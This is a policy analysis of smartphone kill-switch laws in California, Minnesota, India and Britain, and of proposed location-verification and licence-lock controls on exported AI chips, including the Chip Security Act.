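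Two changes, however, loosened the limits on cutting service. A judge can now permanently end a service used in a continuing criminal enterprise, whereas section 7908 required every interruption to stop once the danger had passed. The new rules also don't cover interruptions that result from a search warrant. The ACLU and EFF had objected to this exception in the draft, according to Government Technology's *Advocacy Groups Ask State Commission to Modify Law for Restricting Communication Services*. The final law answers part of the objection by stating that the exception doesn't itself give anyone authority to cut service, but police with a valid warrant still don't have to meet the extra tests.

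The legislature doesn't seem to have updated the phone law to match. A later copy of section 22761 on Legalfina's *Section § 22760* page still refers to section 7908, which no longer exists. A court might read the reference as meaning the new rules. If it didn't, someone challenging a government lock would have to show that disabling a handset counts as interrupting a "communication service" even though the carrier still provides a signal.

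EFF was therefore right that the limits could change while the locks remained, and they changed after only three years. The changes were mostly protective, but nothing guaranteed that. Locks that companies install voluntarily carry the same risk, so they call for as much caution on this point as mandatory ones.

### Attacks on phone owners

Critics also expected criminals and people with grudges to use the switch. The security writer Bruce Schneier worried about the side effects of a feature that "all sorts of people" could use (Schneier, in *Cell Phone Kill Switches Mandatory in California*). He quoted Hanni Fakhoury, a lawyer who signed EFF's letter, warning that stalkers or violent partners could disable a victim's phone. CBS News' *How California's kill-switch law could go awry* listed disgruntled spouses and hackers as other possible abusers. The wireless association CTIA also warned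 about hacking, and Nvidia now makes a similar argument about AI chips.

An attack of this kind had already happened when EFF sent its letter. In late May 2014, iPhone and iPad owners, most of them in Australia, found their devices locked and displaying a demand for money from someone using the name Oleg Pliss. The attacker had signed in to the victims' Apple accounts and used Find My iPhone to lock the devices and show the message. Apple denied that anyone had broken into iCloud itself and told affected users to change their passwords. The victims had probably used the same passwords on other services, from which someone had stolen them.

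The attack did less harm to owners who had already set a passcode, because they could use it to unlock the device. If an owner had no passcode, the attacker could set one the owner didn't know, and the owner then had to restore the device or get help from Apple.

The Australian case confirms EFF's claim that other people can exploit an owner's lock. No law required the feature, and the attack came more than a year before California's law applied, so the case doesn't show that a mandate creates the danger. But a mandate that gives more people such a lock also gives attackers more potential victims. The case is also an argument for soft locks, because a hard lock would have permanently disabled every victim's device, even if the victim paid the ransom.

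In October 2014 a security researcher reported a different weakness, in Samsung's Find My Mobile service. Some Samsung phones didn't properly check where a lock command had come from, so an attacker could lock a phone with a code of their choosing without first stealing the owner's password. The argument that owner-controlled locks are safe because only the owner has the credentials therefore depends on the phone checking those credentials correctly. The report described a vulnerability, not a series of attacks like the one in Australia.

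Better account security helps only with some of these problems, because Apple and Google made remote locking easy so that theft victims could act quickly. An attacker with a stolen Apple password can also mark the owner's phone as lost without the usual second verification code. Both companies rely on the owner's passcode to limit the damage.

California's law only partly addresses the fear that an attacker could stop someone from calling for help. It neither requires nor prohibits a lock that blocks calls to 911. Separate rules protect those calls by requiring wireless providers to let customers call 911. Even if those calls go through, a victim could lose the ability to call a friend or a shelter, which may matter more to someone living with an abusive partner.

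### The search for government use

There appears to be no documented case of an American government agency using Activation Lock, or its Android equivalents, to disable a person's phone against their will. Employers, including public ones, lock phones they own, but that isn't what EFF predicted.

In August 2014, around the time California's bill passed, protests followed a fatal police shooting in Ferguson, Missouri. The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote that officers there might have used a kill switch alongside tear gas if Missouri had had such a law. The Register's *Super Cali signs a kill-switch, campaigners say it's atrocious* (2014) said they probably would have. But many people in Ferguson presumably carried iPhones that already had Lost Mode and Activation Lock, and section 7908 didn't apply in Missouri. Police could have tried to use Apple's system without a state mandate,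 but apparently didn't. They may not have thought of it, or Apple might have refused.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence where people would be more likely to notice one. If police locked hundreds of phones at a protest, the owners would see it happen together, and there would be reporters among them. The Australian attack became international news within days, although its victims were scattered and didn't know one another. Someone who was the only person affected might blame a fault or a forgotten password. Until 2017, California's rules required the agency to inform the service provider but not the customer.

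Some rough numbers show the difference. Suppose that before looking at the record, someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an American agency has locked phones en masse at least once, and a 95 percent chance that the public would have heard about it. With no reports, the probability falls to about 0.6 percent:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.006

If the starting estimate for secret use against individuals is also 10 percent, but the public would hear of it only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 8 percent. These inputs are guesses, but the gap between the results doesn't depend much on the starting estimate. More than a decade without reports is good evidence against mass use in the United States but weak evidence against rare, targeted use.

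The record is also a poor guide to what a government would do in a severe crisis, or in a country with weaker courts and press. American police have had easier methods, such as seizing a phone or asking for the network to be shut off, so they have had little reason to find out whether Apple or Google would lock phones for them. Those alternatives may explain their restraint better than the legal limits or the design of the lock.

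## Who supported the mandate, who resisted it, and why it lasted

Minnesota and California have kept their phone laws for more than a decade, despite the warnings about police and hackers. This may reflect public acceptance, which can mean four different things: people tell pollsters they like the idea, their representatives vote for it, phone owners leave the lock on when they could turn it off, or nobody bothers to campaign against the law.

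### Duckworth's survey

The best-known evidence of public support comes from William Duckworth, who taught statistics and analytics at Creighton University in Nebraska. In February 2014 he commissioned the survey company ResearchNow to question 1,200 smartphone users. CIO Australia's *Smartphone kill switch could save consumers $2.6b per year says report* gives the main results:

- 99 percent thought carriers should let all customers disable a stolen phone.
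- 93 percent thought customers shouldn't have to pay extra for this.
- 83 percent thought a kill switch would reduce phone theft.

In a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 99 percent figure would be less than one percentage point. The wording is a bigger problem, because few people would refuse a free option to disable their own phone after a theft. None of the three results measures opinion on a legal requirement, a lock that is on by default, or the risk that someone else might use the lock. CTIA, the carriers' trade association, promised customers such a tool and still opposed state laws requiring one, so a respondent could consistently have wanted the tool and opposed a mandate.

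The survey answers also don't show that people wanted owner control in particular. In KIOS's *Creighton research looks at impact of kill switch for smartphones* (2014), Duckworth describes phoning Verizon or AT&T to report a theft and having the company "flip a switch", and compares the kill switch to cancelling a lost credit card. In both examples, the owner asks and a company gives the command. Most respondents had probably never thought about the difference between owner control and company control.

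The results suggest that people wanted the lock for more than deterrence. At least 16 percent of respondents supported the option without saying that it would reduce theft. They may have wanted to protect their data or to deny the thief a working phone.

Duckworth's first estimate, in March 2014, was that a kill switch would save consumers $2.6 billion a year. About $580 million of that was the cost of replacing stolen phones. The other $2 billion would come from customers switching to cheaper insurance that didn't cover theft, which he thought at least half of them would do.

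In July Duckworth raised his total estimate to $3.4 billion (Creighton University, *Study shows kill switch in mobile phones could save consumers*, 2014). Consumer Reports had by then estimated that thefts had nearly doubled, to 3.1 million a year, so he raised the cost of replacing stolen phones to $1.1 billion. Both his earlier and later replacement figures work out to about $360 per stolen phone, so the increase in replacement cost depends on the new theft estimate, which may rest on only a few dozen survey respondents.

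The $3.4 billion is a maximum because it assumes that the lock stops nearly all thefts and that people change their insurance as they told Duckworth they would. If the lock only halved thefts, the saving on replacements would be about $550 million, and customers would have more reason to keep their theft cover. About two-thirds of the total comes from lower insurance spending, and the university acknowledged in its release that consumers would gain at the expense of insurers and the wireless industry. Much of the $3.4 billion would therefore be a transfer from companies to customers, not a saving for the country as a whole.

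### The police and prosecutors' case

Police and prosecutors argued that a phone nobody could reuse would not be worth stealing, and that the companies had a duty to build one. George Gascón, the San Francisco district attorney, told Consumer Reports that "corporations have an obligation to be good corporate citizens," which he said included making a safe product. The Christian Science Monitor repeated the remark. On this view, a phone that attracts robbers has something like a design defect, even though the robber does the harm.

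Violent phone thefts made that argument hard to oppose. Supporters of California's bill pointed to recent killings in Oakland and Los Angeles connected with phone theft. Henson writes in *Can ‘Kill Switch’ Laws Put An End To Smartphone Thefts?* that Minnesota legislators acted partly in response to a series of violent phone robberies on the University of Minnesota campus.

Some of the campaign's claims went beyond its evidence. Two days before the California Senate first voted on the bill, Gascón and the Los Angeles police chief, Charlie Beck, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that robberies and thefts involving smartphones were the most common property crimes in America. The country had no official statistics on phone theft that could support this. They also wrote that Colombian drug cartels traded in stolen phones, which may have been true but was little indication of how much of the trade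 the cartels controlled.

Leno's office said every statewide law enforcement organization in California backed the bill, according to the Consumer Federation of California, a campaign group that also supported it. The bill still failed its first Senate vote, on 24 April. Two weeks later, after Leno had softened the text, five Democrats switched their votes from no to yes. Most Republicans remained opposed, though four voted for the final version in August. These votes are good evidence that legislators accepted a lock with a setup prompt. They had rejected a version that required shops to sell every phone with the lock already on.

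### The carriers' objections

The carriers and CTIA opposed a mandate, arguing that hackers could exploit a kill switch, that laws that varied by state would burden the industry, and that customers already had adequate tools.

CTIA warned about hacking (Smith, *Consumers Save $2.5 Billion A Year*), and the ransom attack on Australian iPhone owners soon showed that the danger was real. But CTIA's members promised in April 2014 to provide much the same lock voluntarily, and carriers were already selling iPhones that had one. After that, the risk of hacking still justified designing the lock carefully, but it was a poor reason to oppose the bill.

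When Minnesota passed its act, Jamie Hastings, a CTIA vice president, warned that legislating state by state would stifle innovation. New York, California and Congress were all considering bills at the time, so the industry could not know what it would have to build. The burden turned out to be small, because a free lock that met California's standard would also satisfy Minnesota's. The concern would have been more serious if one state had required a hard lock and another a soft one.

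The existing tools Hastings listed were the industry's database of stolen phones, its public education campaigns and anti-theft apps. According to CIO Australia, CTIA itself had acknowledged earlier in 2014 that the database's limited international reach was a weakness. Apps were little better, because resetting the phone removes an ordinary app.

### Whether money explains the resistance

Gascón, however, said carriers didn't want to lose the profits they made on theft insurance, according to PhoneArena's *New study*. The trade magazine Warranty Week had calculated that the four largest carriers took in $7.8 billion in phone insurance premiums in a year. Critics also noted that CTIA's board included executives from companies that insured phones. CIO Australia named Manny Becerra, a president at Assurant Solutions, and Bret Comolli, the chairman of Asurion.

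The carriers did have a financial interest, but the $7.8 billion overstates it. Premiums are income before claims are deducted, and the policies covered lost phones as well as stolen ones. A fall in theft would at first help whoever paid the claims, because customers would make fewer claims while paying the same premiums. The business would suffer only when customers noticed that theft was less common and bought cheaper cover. Duckworth found that at least half would do so, which supports Gascón's charge, and Duckworth's estimate of $2.3 billion a year is a better guide to the income at risk.

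The charge about replacement sales is weaker. According to the Consumer Federation of California, Gascón claimed that theft created a $30 billion market for replacement phones. Duckworth, who also favoured a kill switch, put the cost of replacing stolen phones at $1.1 billion, less than 4% of that. Elsewhere, campaigners gave $30 billion as the total cost of phone theft to consumers, so someone seems to have presented that total as replacement sales.

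Critics also pointed to political donations. The Los Angeles Times columnist George Skelton reported that telecom companies had given nearly $1.4 million to California's state senators, half of it from AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile. But a kill-switch bill was a small part of what the carriers wanted from the state. The donations also can't explain why five senators changed sides in two weeks. The amendments and the bad publicity after the first vote are more likely causes.

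Law enforcement officials disclosed the most damaging evidence against the carriers, an industry email about Samsung's 2013 offer to install a kill switch on its phones. The Consumer Federation of California said the email showed that all the major American carriers had refused to sell phones with this feature, and it called the refusal in effect a boycott.

That is a campaign group's summary of an email that prosecutors chose to release, so it can't establish why the carriers refused. They may have disliked the particular software, its cost or the extra customer service calls. They sold iPhones with Activation Lock that same autumn, so they weren't refusing every phone with a lock. Bargaining power is one likely reason they treated Apple differently. Apple controlled its own software and had customers who would change carrier to get an iPhone, while makers of Android phones depended more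 on carriers to accept what they preloaded.

In the voluntary commitment of April 2014, carriers promised to permit anti-theft tools on the phones they sold. They would have had little reason to promise this if they had never blocked such tools, so the commitment makes their refusal easier to believe.

The industry mainly replied in public that a law was unnecessary because companies were already acting. That doesn't answer the charge about their motives, but it weakens the claim that they were determined to protect their insurance income, since the tool they promised also threatened that income. The carriers may have resisted for money in 2013 and then given way when a law began to look likely. Without records of their internal discussions, it is hard to conclude more.

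### Why Apple and Microsoft stopped opposing the bill

The manufacturers had less to lose from a lock. Samsung had offered one, and Apple advertised its own. Apple and Microsoft still opposed SB 962 until Leno amended it in May 2014. He didn't say which changes mattered to which company, but the state of their products that spring suggests an answer.

The important change for Apple was probably the setup prompt. The original bill required shops to sell phones with the kill switch already on, which they could not have done with iPhones because Activation Lock can't start until the buyer signs in. The prompt also let Apple put the choice to its customers without involving shop staff.

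Microsoft's difficulty was probably the deadline, since its lock did not yet survive a reset. The amendments gave it six more months, until July 2015, to fix that. They also removed tablets, which Microsoft also sold, from the mandate.

By then both companies had signed CTIA's commitment, with the same July deadline. The amended bill required little of them that they hadn't already promised, and to keep fighting it, they would have had to oppose the police over a feature they planned to ship anyway. When the bill passed, Techlicious wrote that most major manufacturers had already agreed to meet the deadline and that the law would add the threat of a fine. Carriers had no comparable reason to drop their opposition. The Consumer Federation of California still listed AT&T and other telecom companies as opponents after the governor had signed the bill.

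### How many owners left the lock on

Whether owners keep the lock on is a stricter test of acceptance than a poll, because they can turn it off. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many do. The closest figure comes from a Metropolitan Police sample of stolen iPhones, 70 percent of which had Activation Lock on. The share among all owners could be higher, because thieves who knew the passcode may have turned the lock off before the phones were checked.

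Surveys give much lower figures. The comparison site uSwitch found that only 34 percent of people had tracking tools enabled, according to Mobile News' *Met Police chief demands vendors act on phone theft*. This survey and the police sample aren't directly comparable, because uSwitch asked people about their own phones, and many iPhone owners may not know that Find My came on when they signed in. Still, the difference is roughly what we would expect if most owners keep the default setting. Ernest Doku of uSwitch blamed menus that hide the best safety features and argued that those features should turn on automatically.

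American owners were no more active when the laws began. Consumer Reports (2015) found that only 46 percent of respondents locked their screens with a four-digit PIN or something stronger. It also expected kill switches to take a long time to reach all Android models, because each phone company updated its software separately. Low use of kill switches in 2015 would therefore have reflected old phones that lacked them as much as owners' wishes.

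A high rate is also weak evidence of approval, because someone who has never opened the Find My settings hasn't decided to accept the lock. It would be more informative to know how many people looked at the setting and then turned it off, or how many opted out after a bad experience, such as being unable to set up a phone they had bought second-hand.

### Five explanations for the laws' survival

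Neither state has repealed its law, and there seems to have been no organized campaign for repeal. This shows acceptance only in the weakest sense, since legislatures leave many laws in force that nobody would pass again.

Visible crime explains why the laws passed better than it explains why they lasted. People had seen or heard of phone robberies, and the campus attacks in Minnesota gave legislators a local reason to act. But phone theft had already declined by the time the requirements began to apply. Interest in repeal didn't grow as the fear of robbery faded, as it might have if that fear had been the main support for the laws.

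Low cost is a better explanation. The lock is mostly software, and companies don't charge separately for it. The people it hurts are owners who forget their passwords and honest buyers of locked phones. They are scattered, and they usually blame Apple or the seller. They have no reason to blame California's lawmakers, because the same phone would lock in a state without such a law.

The right to opt out may also have prevented a backlash, since owners who object can turn the lock off without changing the law. But if few owners know about the setting, it can't have satisfied many objectors. The opt-out may have mattered more in 2014, when legislators could point to it in answering critics, though the EFF still opposed the bill.

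Owner control could work in a similar way. When owners usually use a lock against thieves, it harms few innocent people, and those people can normally reverse it. If police had used the locks against protesters, the laws would probably have become controversial. No such use is publicly known in the United States, though that may be because police had easier methods.

Finally, the laws mostly required what companies already sold or had promised. Once every large manufacturer offered a lock, repeal would have changed almost nothing about the phones on sale. Carriers therefore had no reason to spend money on repeal, and civil liberties groups could not have used it to get rid of the locks. This explanation is the simplest because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the laws.

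All five conditions held in California and Minnesota, so we can't tell from those states which one mattered. India and Britain are somewhat more informative because they lacked some of the conditions.

| | California's law | India's order | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2014 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Who could ask for a phone to be disabled | Not stated; in practice the owner | The owner, through a government service | The owner, a seller or a "relevant authority" |
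| Could the user opt out | Yes | Not on the order's wording | No opt-out included |
| Did phones already have the function | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Result | Still in force | Withdrawn within a week | Withdrawn without a vote |

### India's order to preload an anti-theft app

On 28 November 2025, India's Department of Telecommunications ordered phone makers to install a government app, Sanchar Saathi, on new phones within 90 days. Users can report a lost or stolen phone through the app, and carriers then block its IMEI nationwide through a government system. An owner who recovers the phone can ask to have it unblocked. Users can also report fraudulent calls and see which mobile connections are registered in their name.

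The order required makers to show the app prominently during setup and to ensure that nobody disabled or restricted its functions. It also required them to add the app to phones already in the supply chain through software updates. Opposition politicians and digital rights groups called it a tool for surveillance. Reuters reported that Apple did not plan to comply. The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, then said that users could delete the app, which seemed to conflict with the order's wording.

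The government withdrew the requirement on 3 December, saying that people were adopting the app voluntarily and that 14 million had downloaded it, with 600,000 registering in a single day. Given the timing, the protest is a more convincing explanation. Downloads had risen because the dispute put the app in the news.

India's order had an anti-theft purpose and cost phone makers little, but those two conditions weren't enough to keep it in place. Owners had some control, since they could ask for a block and ask to have it removed, but they couldn't opt out, and the state ran the system. The government kept the app but made it optional, which suggests that opting out mattered to the critics.

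But critics mainly feared what government software might read on their phones, not remote disabling. India had offered nationwide IMEI blocking since 2023, apparently without comparable protest, and deleting the app would not have taken a phone out of that system. The Indian case is therefore good evidence that people may reject a compulsory state app even when it helps theft victims, but weaker evidence about how they would react to a government that could disable phones without installing anything on them.

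Unlike California's law, the order also required something that phones didn't already have. Apple could accept SB 962 because it already sold phones with the lock. To comply in India, it would have had to put a government's app on its phones, and other governments might then have asked for the same. A powerful company therefore had a reason to resist from the first day, in addition to the public protest. The government gave way under both pressures at once, so this case doesn't show how much each one mattered.

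### The British campaign for a law

Britain's police began by asking companies to act voluntarily. The Metropolitan Police wanted Apple and Google to block any phone reported stolen from reconnecting to their cloud services anywhere in the world. It also wanted a locked phone to display its IMEI so officers could return it to its owner. In October 2025 a committee of MPs complained to the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, that Apple, Samsung and Google were not using technical measures that could "design out" phone theft, according to Paul in *Tech giants 'not doing enough' to combat phone theft, MPs warn*.

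Some members of the House of Lords then tried to require cloud blocking by law. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), from a website that republishes parliamentary records, has Baroness Neville-Rolfe moving a first version in January on behalf of Lord Jackson of Peterborough. Jackson brought back a revised amendment on 4 March. It would have worked as follows:

1. Someone sends the cloud provider a written notice that a phone is lost or stolen, with its IMEI and evidence of their right to report it.
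2. The provider blocks the phone from its consumer cloud services, as far as this is technically possible.
3. The provider tells the National Crime Agency and the local police.
4. Anyone entitled to report the phone can appeal or have the block reversed if there was a mistake or a fraud, or if the owner gets the phone back.

This block would have applied whether or not the owner had left Activation Lock on, so it could have covered phones whose locks thieves had removed. It would also have let more people trigger the block. According to Parallel Parliament, the notice could come from the owner, a "legitimate seller" such as a manufacturer or online marketplace, or a "relevant authority", which the amendment didn't define.

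Used phones are the hard case because someone could sell one for cash, keep the original receipt and then report it stolen. The provider would have apparently good evidence for blocking the phone, and the honest buyer would have to appeal. Because the amendment protected providers from liability for any loss a block caused, the buyer couldn't claim compensation from the provider for the weeks without a working phone.

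The amendment had support from Conservative peers, a former head of the Metropolitan Police and Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee. According to Parallel Parliament, Neville-Rolfe said she had seen distressed people in an Apple store having to buy replacements, and argued that retailers benefit from these emergency sales. She gave no figures for how much retailers earn from them. Gascón had made a similar charge against the American carriers.

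The government declined to accept the amendment. Jackson disputed the minister's view that the technology wasn't ready, and said Samsung and Google had told the committee it was. He withdrew the amendment shortly before midnight without a vote, saying he would have pressed for one at a better hour. The undefined "relevant authority" doesn't seem to be the reason the amendment failed. Perhaps peers trusted the police more than EFF did, or the proposal had too little chance of passing to attract much scrutiny.

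Later that month Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, said he would ask the Home Secretary to legislate if the industry hadn't made concrete commitments by 1 June. According to Bennett's *Met chief tells tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'*, he wanted extra identity checks and time delays before anyone could reset a phone, limits on selling parts without matching serial numbers, and the ability to block devices worldwide in real time. Police also called for protections to be on by default, according to LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'*. People in the industry replied that the real problem was the resale market abroad and that modern phones already had strong protection, much as CTIA had pointed to existing tools in 2014.

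The UK government preferred to give companies more time to act voluntarily. In a written answer of 26 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2026), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said the government would consider "any necessary action" if companies failed to make meaningful progress.

By the deadline, Apple had turned on Stolen Device Protection by default. The police announced their agreement with Apple in June but still wrote to the Home Secretary. They asked for a law requiring all phone companies to publish data on stolen devices and reconnections, and for the Home Office to begin preparing minimum technical standards. To support these requests, the Metropolitan Police cited a May online poll of 1,109 adults by the research company Yonder, in which 83 percent backed permanently blocking stolen smartphones.

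Like Duckworth's survey, this result shows that people dislike phone thieves, but not whether respondents had thought about who would order a block or about owners who recover their phones. Taken literally, permanent blocking is a hard lock, which neither Minnesota nor California required. Some respondents may have meant only that thieves should never be able to use a stolen phone.

There is now a better argument for taking some control away from owners. *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (Metropolitan Police, 2026), in an October 2026 update, describes criminals contacting victims after a theft, posing as trusted organizations to ask for their account details, and sometimes threatening them. Criminals gain from deceiving or threatening owners only if owners can unlock the phone. A block that only the provider could lift would remove that pressure on owners,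 but it would also leave honest owners dependent on the provider's judgement.

As of 8 October 2026, Britain has no such law. The police have softened their position since June, when they asked the Home Office to begin preparing standards. They now say the government should consider legislation so that companies maintain their commitments. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, welcomed the fall in thefts and promised further work with phone companies, but she did not promise any requirement for devices. The only new power she described lets police search properties without a warrant for stolen goods that have been located electronically.

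Britain has not yet adopted a mandate, despite highly visible phone theft, strong police support and a favourable poll. Apple's voluntary change probably made one seem less urgent. In California, the industry's promises improved the bill's chances, because they removed two powerful opponents while Leno kept pressing for a law. Existing products can therefore make a mandate easier to pass or give a government a reason not to pursue one. Once a mandate has passed, they leave people little reason to oppose it, which probably explains the American laws' survival better than public enthusiasm does. A law that forced companies to build a lock they didn't want, or let someone other than the owner activate it, would face opposition that Minnesota and California never had to overcome after 2015.

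## What has been proposed for AI chips

Lawmakers who want control over exported AI chips are mainly worried about diversion, the movement of an export-controlled chip to a country or user not permitted to have it. Often a company buys the chip openly, rather than stealing it, and then ships it to China or sells it to someone who will. The main proposals are therefore meant to check what a chip's owner has done with it, and they do little to protect the owner.

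### Why lawmakers want to follow exported chips

Exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast justifies these controls by saying he wants confidence that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, fears that China could use large arrays of these chips to design weapons.

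The licence covers the sale, but BIS has few ways to track the chip afterwards. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that BIS has "no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas. Nvidia had publicly claimed that it couldn't track its products after selling them.

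Several criminal cases drew attention to chip smuggling. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave new urgency to legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. It also cites a plot to send China 600 chips worth $170 million, or about $283,000 each, a price that suggests the items were probably servers containing several chips.

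Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for legislation, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024. Nvidia has called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Both organizations have an interest in how large the smuggling appears. Nvidia's statement also covers only the diversion that officials and journalists have found, which could be a small part of the total.

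Supporters argue that tracking could also make exports easier. The findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggest that better detection of smuggling would let the government approve larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Without better detection, officials who suspect smuggling through a country such as Malaysia can do little except restrict sales to everyone there.

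### Three designs

An owner-controlled lock would work for a chip much as it does for a phone, except that the company that owns the chip would hold the credentials. A cloud company could, for example, set its chips to start only after contacting the company's own server. A chip stolen from a warehouse would then be useless to the thief. But this lock wouldn't stop a company from smuggling chips it had bought, because that company would hold the credentials.

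Location verification checks where a chip is and reports the result to the chip's maker or a government, but it doesn't disable the chip. If the check shows that a chip may be in China, officials still have to investigate, prosecute the seller or refuse the next export licence.

Remote disabling lets a chip's maker or a government stop the chip even if its owner wants to keep it running. Either could use a kill switch or a licence lock, which makes the chip stop working, or work less well, without a valid authorization.

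| | Owner-controlled lock | Location verification | Licence lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Deter theft from the owner | Detect diversion | Prevent use after diversion |
| Who controls it | The chip's owner | The maker or a government receives the result | The maker or a government issues the licence |
| Effect on a chip in the wrong country | None, unless the owner locks it | None; the chip keeps working | The chip stops or slows when its licence runs out |
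| Who can restore a disabled chip | The owner | Not applicable | The licence issuer |

### How signal delay shows where a chip is

*Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), a law journal note, divides chip geolocation methods into three families: those that rely on the device's own report, those based on network topology, and those based on delay. A smuggler can falsify a device's own report, so proposals for Congress have concentrated on delay-based methods. These are usually called ping-based location verification, after the "ping" that one computer sends another to time its reply.

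To check where a chip is, a server at a known location sends it a challenge it hasn't seen before. The chip signs the challenge with a key that only it holds and sends back the signature. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. According to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, advanced chips keep this key in an isolated part of the hardware from which nobody can extract it. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so this claim deserves some caution.

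The delay limits the distance because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal has gone to the chip and back in that time, so the chip can be at most

(300 km/ms × 4 ms) / 2 = 600 km away.

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer, even at the speed of light. The chip being checked therefore can't be in Hainan. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the chip's maximum distance from Singapore to 400 km if the whole route were fibre.

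A quick reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one could also come from a nearby chip on a congested network. If a chip in Singapore took 20 milliseconds to answer, the calculation would allow a distance of up to 3,000 km, which includes part of southern China. Fist similarly told Reuters that the check would separate chips that very probably haven't been smuggled from chips that need investigation.

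Supporters disagree about how precisely a chip could be located. Fist expected country-level accuracy, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims about 50 miles. A 50-mile limit requires a reply within roughly 0.8 milliseconds over fibre, including the time the chip takes to sign it. That would require a server near every data centre and very little network delay. Country-level accuracy is probably enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from Malaysia, which is across a narrow strait.

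Smugglers could keep a chip off the internet, and the server would then record only that the chip had stopped answering. If they could copy the secret key out of the chip, they could have a computer near the server answer in its place. Measuring delay also can't reveal who is using a chip. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the chips stay where they are supposed to be. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a separate Commerce Department rule that addresses such rentals, in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

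### How a licence lock would work

A licence lock uses the same kind of cryptography, but the chip checks a signature instead of providing one. The issuer, either the maker or a government, keeps a secret key for signing licences. Every chip contains a matching public key, which can recognize a genuine licence but can't create one. In outline, the exchange has four steps:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its operator sends that number to the issuer with the chip's identity.
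2. The issuer decides whether this operator may still use the chip. If so, it signs a licence that contains the random number and a limit, such as a month's worth of computing.
3. The operator loads the licence, and the chip checks the signature and the number before it starts work.
4. The chip counts down its allowance as it runs. When nothing is left, it stops or slows until it receives another licence.

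The random number keeps an operator from reusing an old licence or copying one from another chip. Counting the work done avoids the need for a clock, which someone with physical access to the chip might set back. Researchers call this approach offline licensing because the chip never has to connect to the internet. An operator could carry the licence into a sealed data centre on a storage device.

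A smuggler can defeat a kill switch that depends on a command from the maker by disconnecting the chip, but a disconnected chip with a licence lock still stops working when its licence runs out. The issuer could also require a recent location check before each renewal, which would eventually disable any chip that stopped responding to the checks.

The same property makes mistakes more damaging. If the issuer's system failed for longer than the licences lasted, lawful data centres would stop along with the smuggled chips. An attacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone. A government that controlled renewals could also withhold them from an ally during a dispute, without sending any command.

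How hard the lock is to remove depends on where the designers put it. Makers might be able to add a licence check to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip, but anyone who found a way to replace the firmware could remove the check. A check built into the chip's circuits would be harder to defeat, but makers could include it only in new chips.

### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting

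In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he would introduce a bill combining location verification with a licence lock. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write rules within six months for tracking chips, to make sure they were where their export licences allowed, and for preventing chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed.

He believed that tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations also told Reuters that the company already tracked the AI chips in its data centres for security. This is good evidence that a willing owner can locate its chips, but weaker evidence that chips can be located when their owner wants to hide them.

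The boot lock would be more complex, and Foster proposed starting discussions about it with chip companies. It isn't part of the Chip Security Act, which he later sponsored with Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. Infobae reports that Foster plans a separate bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence to operate before it could connect. He hasn't published the bill's text, so it is unclear whether the maker or the government would issue the licences, how long they would last or what would happen to chips already sold.

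### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a proposal for detecting diversion. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. By July, a draft substitute in the U.S. House listed on-site audits first among its security mechanisms, so a company might be able to comply without tracking technology.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Huizenga, in *UNANIMOUS*, though Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. Three months later he offered similar text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. In that version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists the mechanisms that the Commerce Department could accept:

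- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the customer is supposed to keep the chips.
- Periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization the department considers reliable. An American company or subsidiary must keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
- Ping-based location verification through a trusted server, using software or firmware.
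- Any other mechanism that can show with significant confidence that a chip hasn't gone to a prohibited destination.

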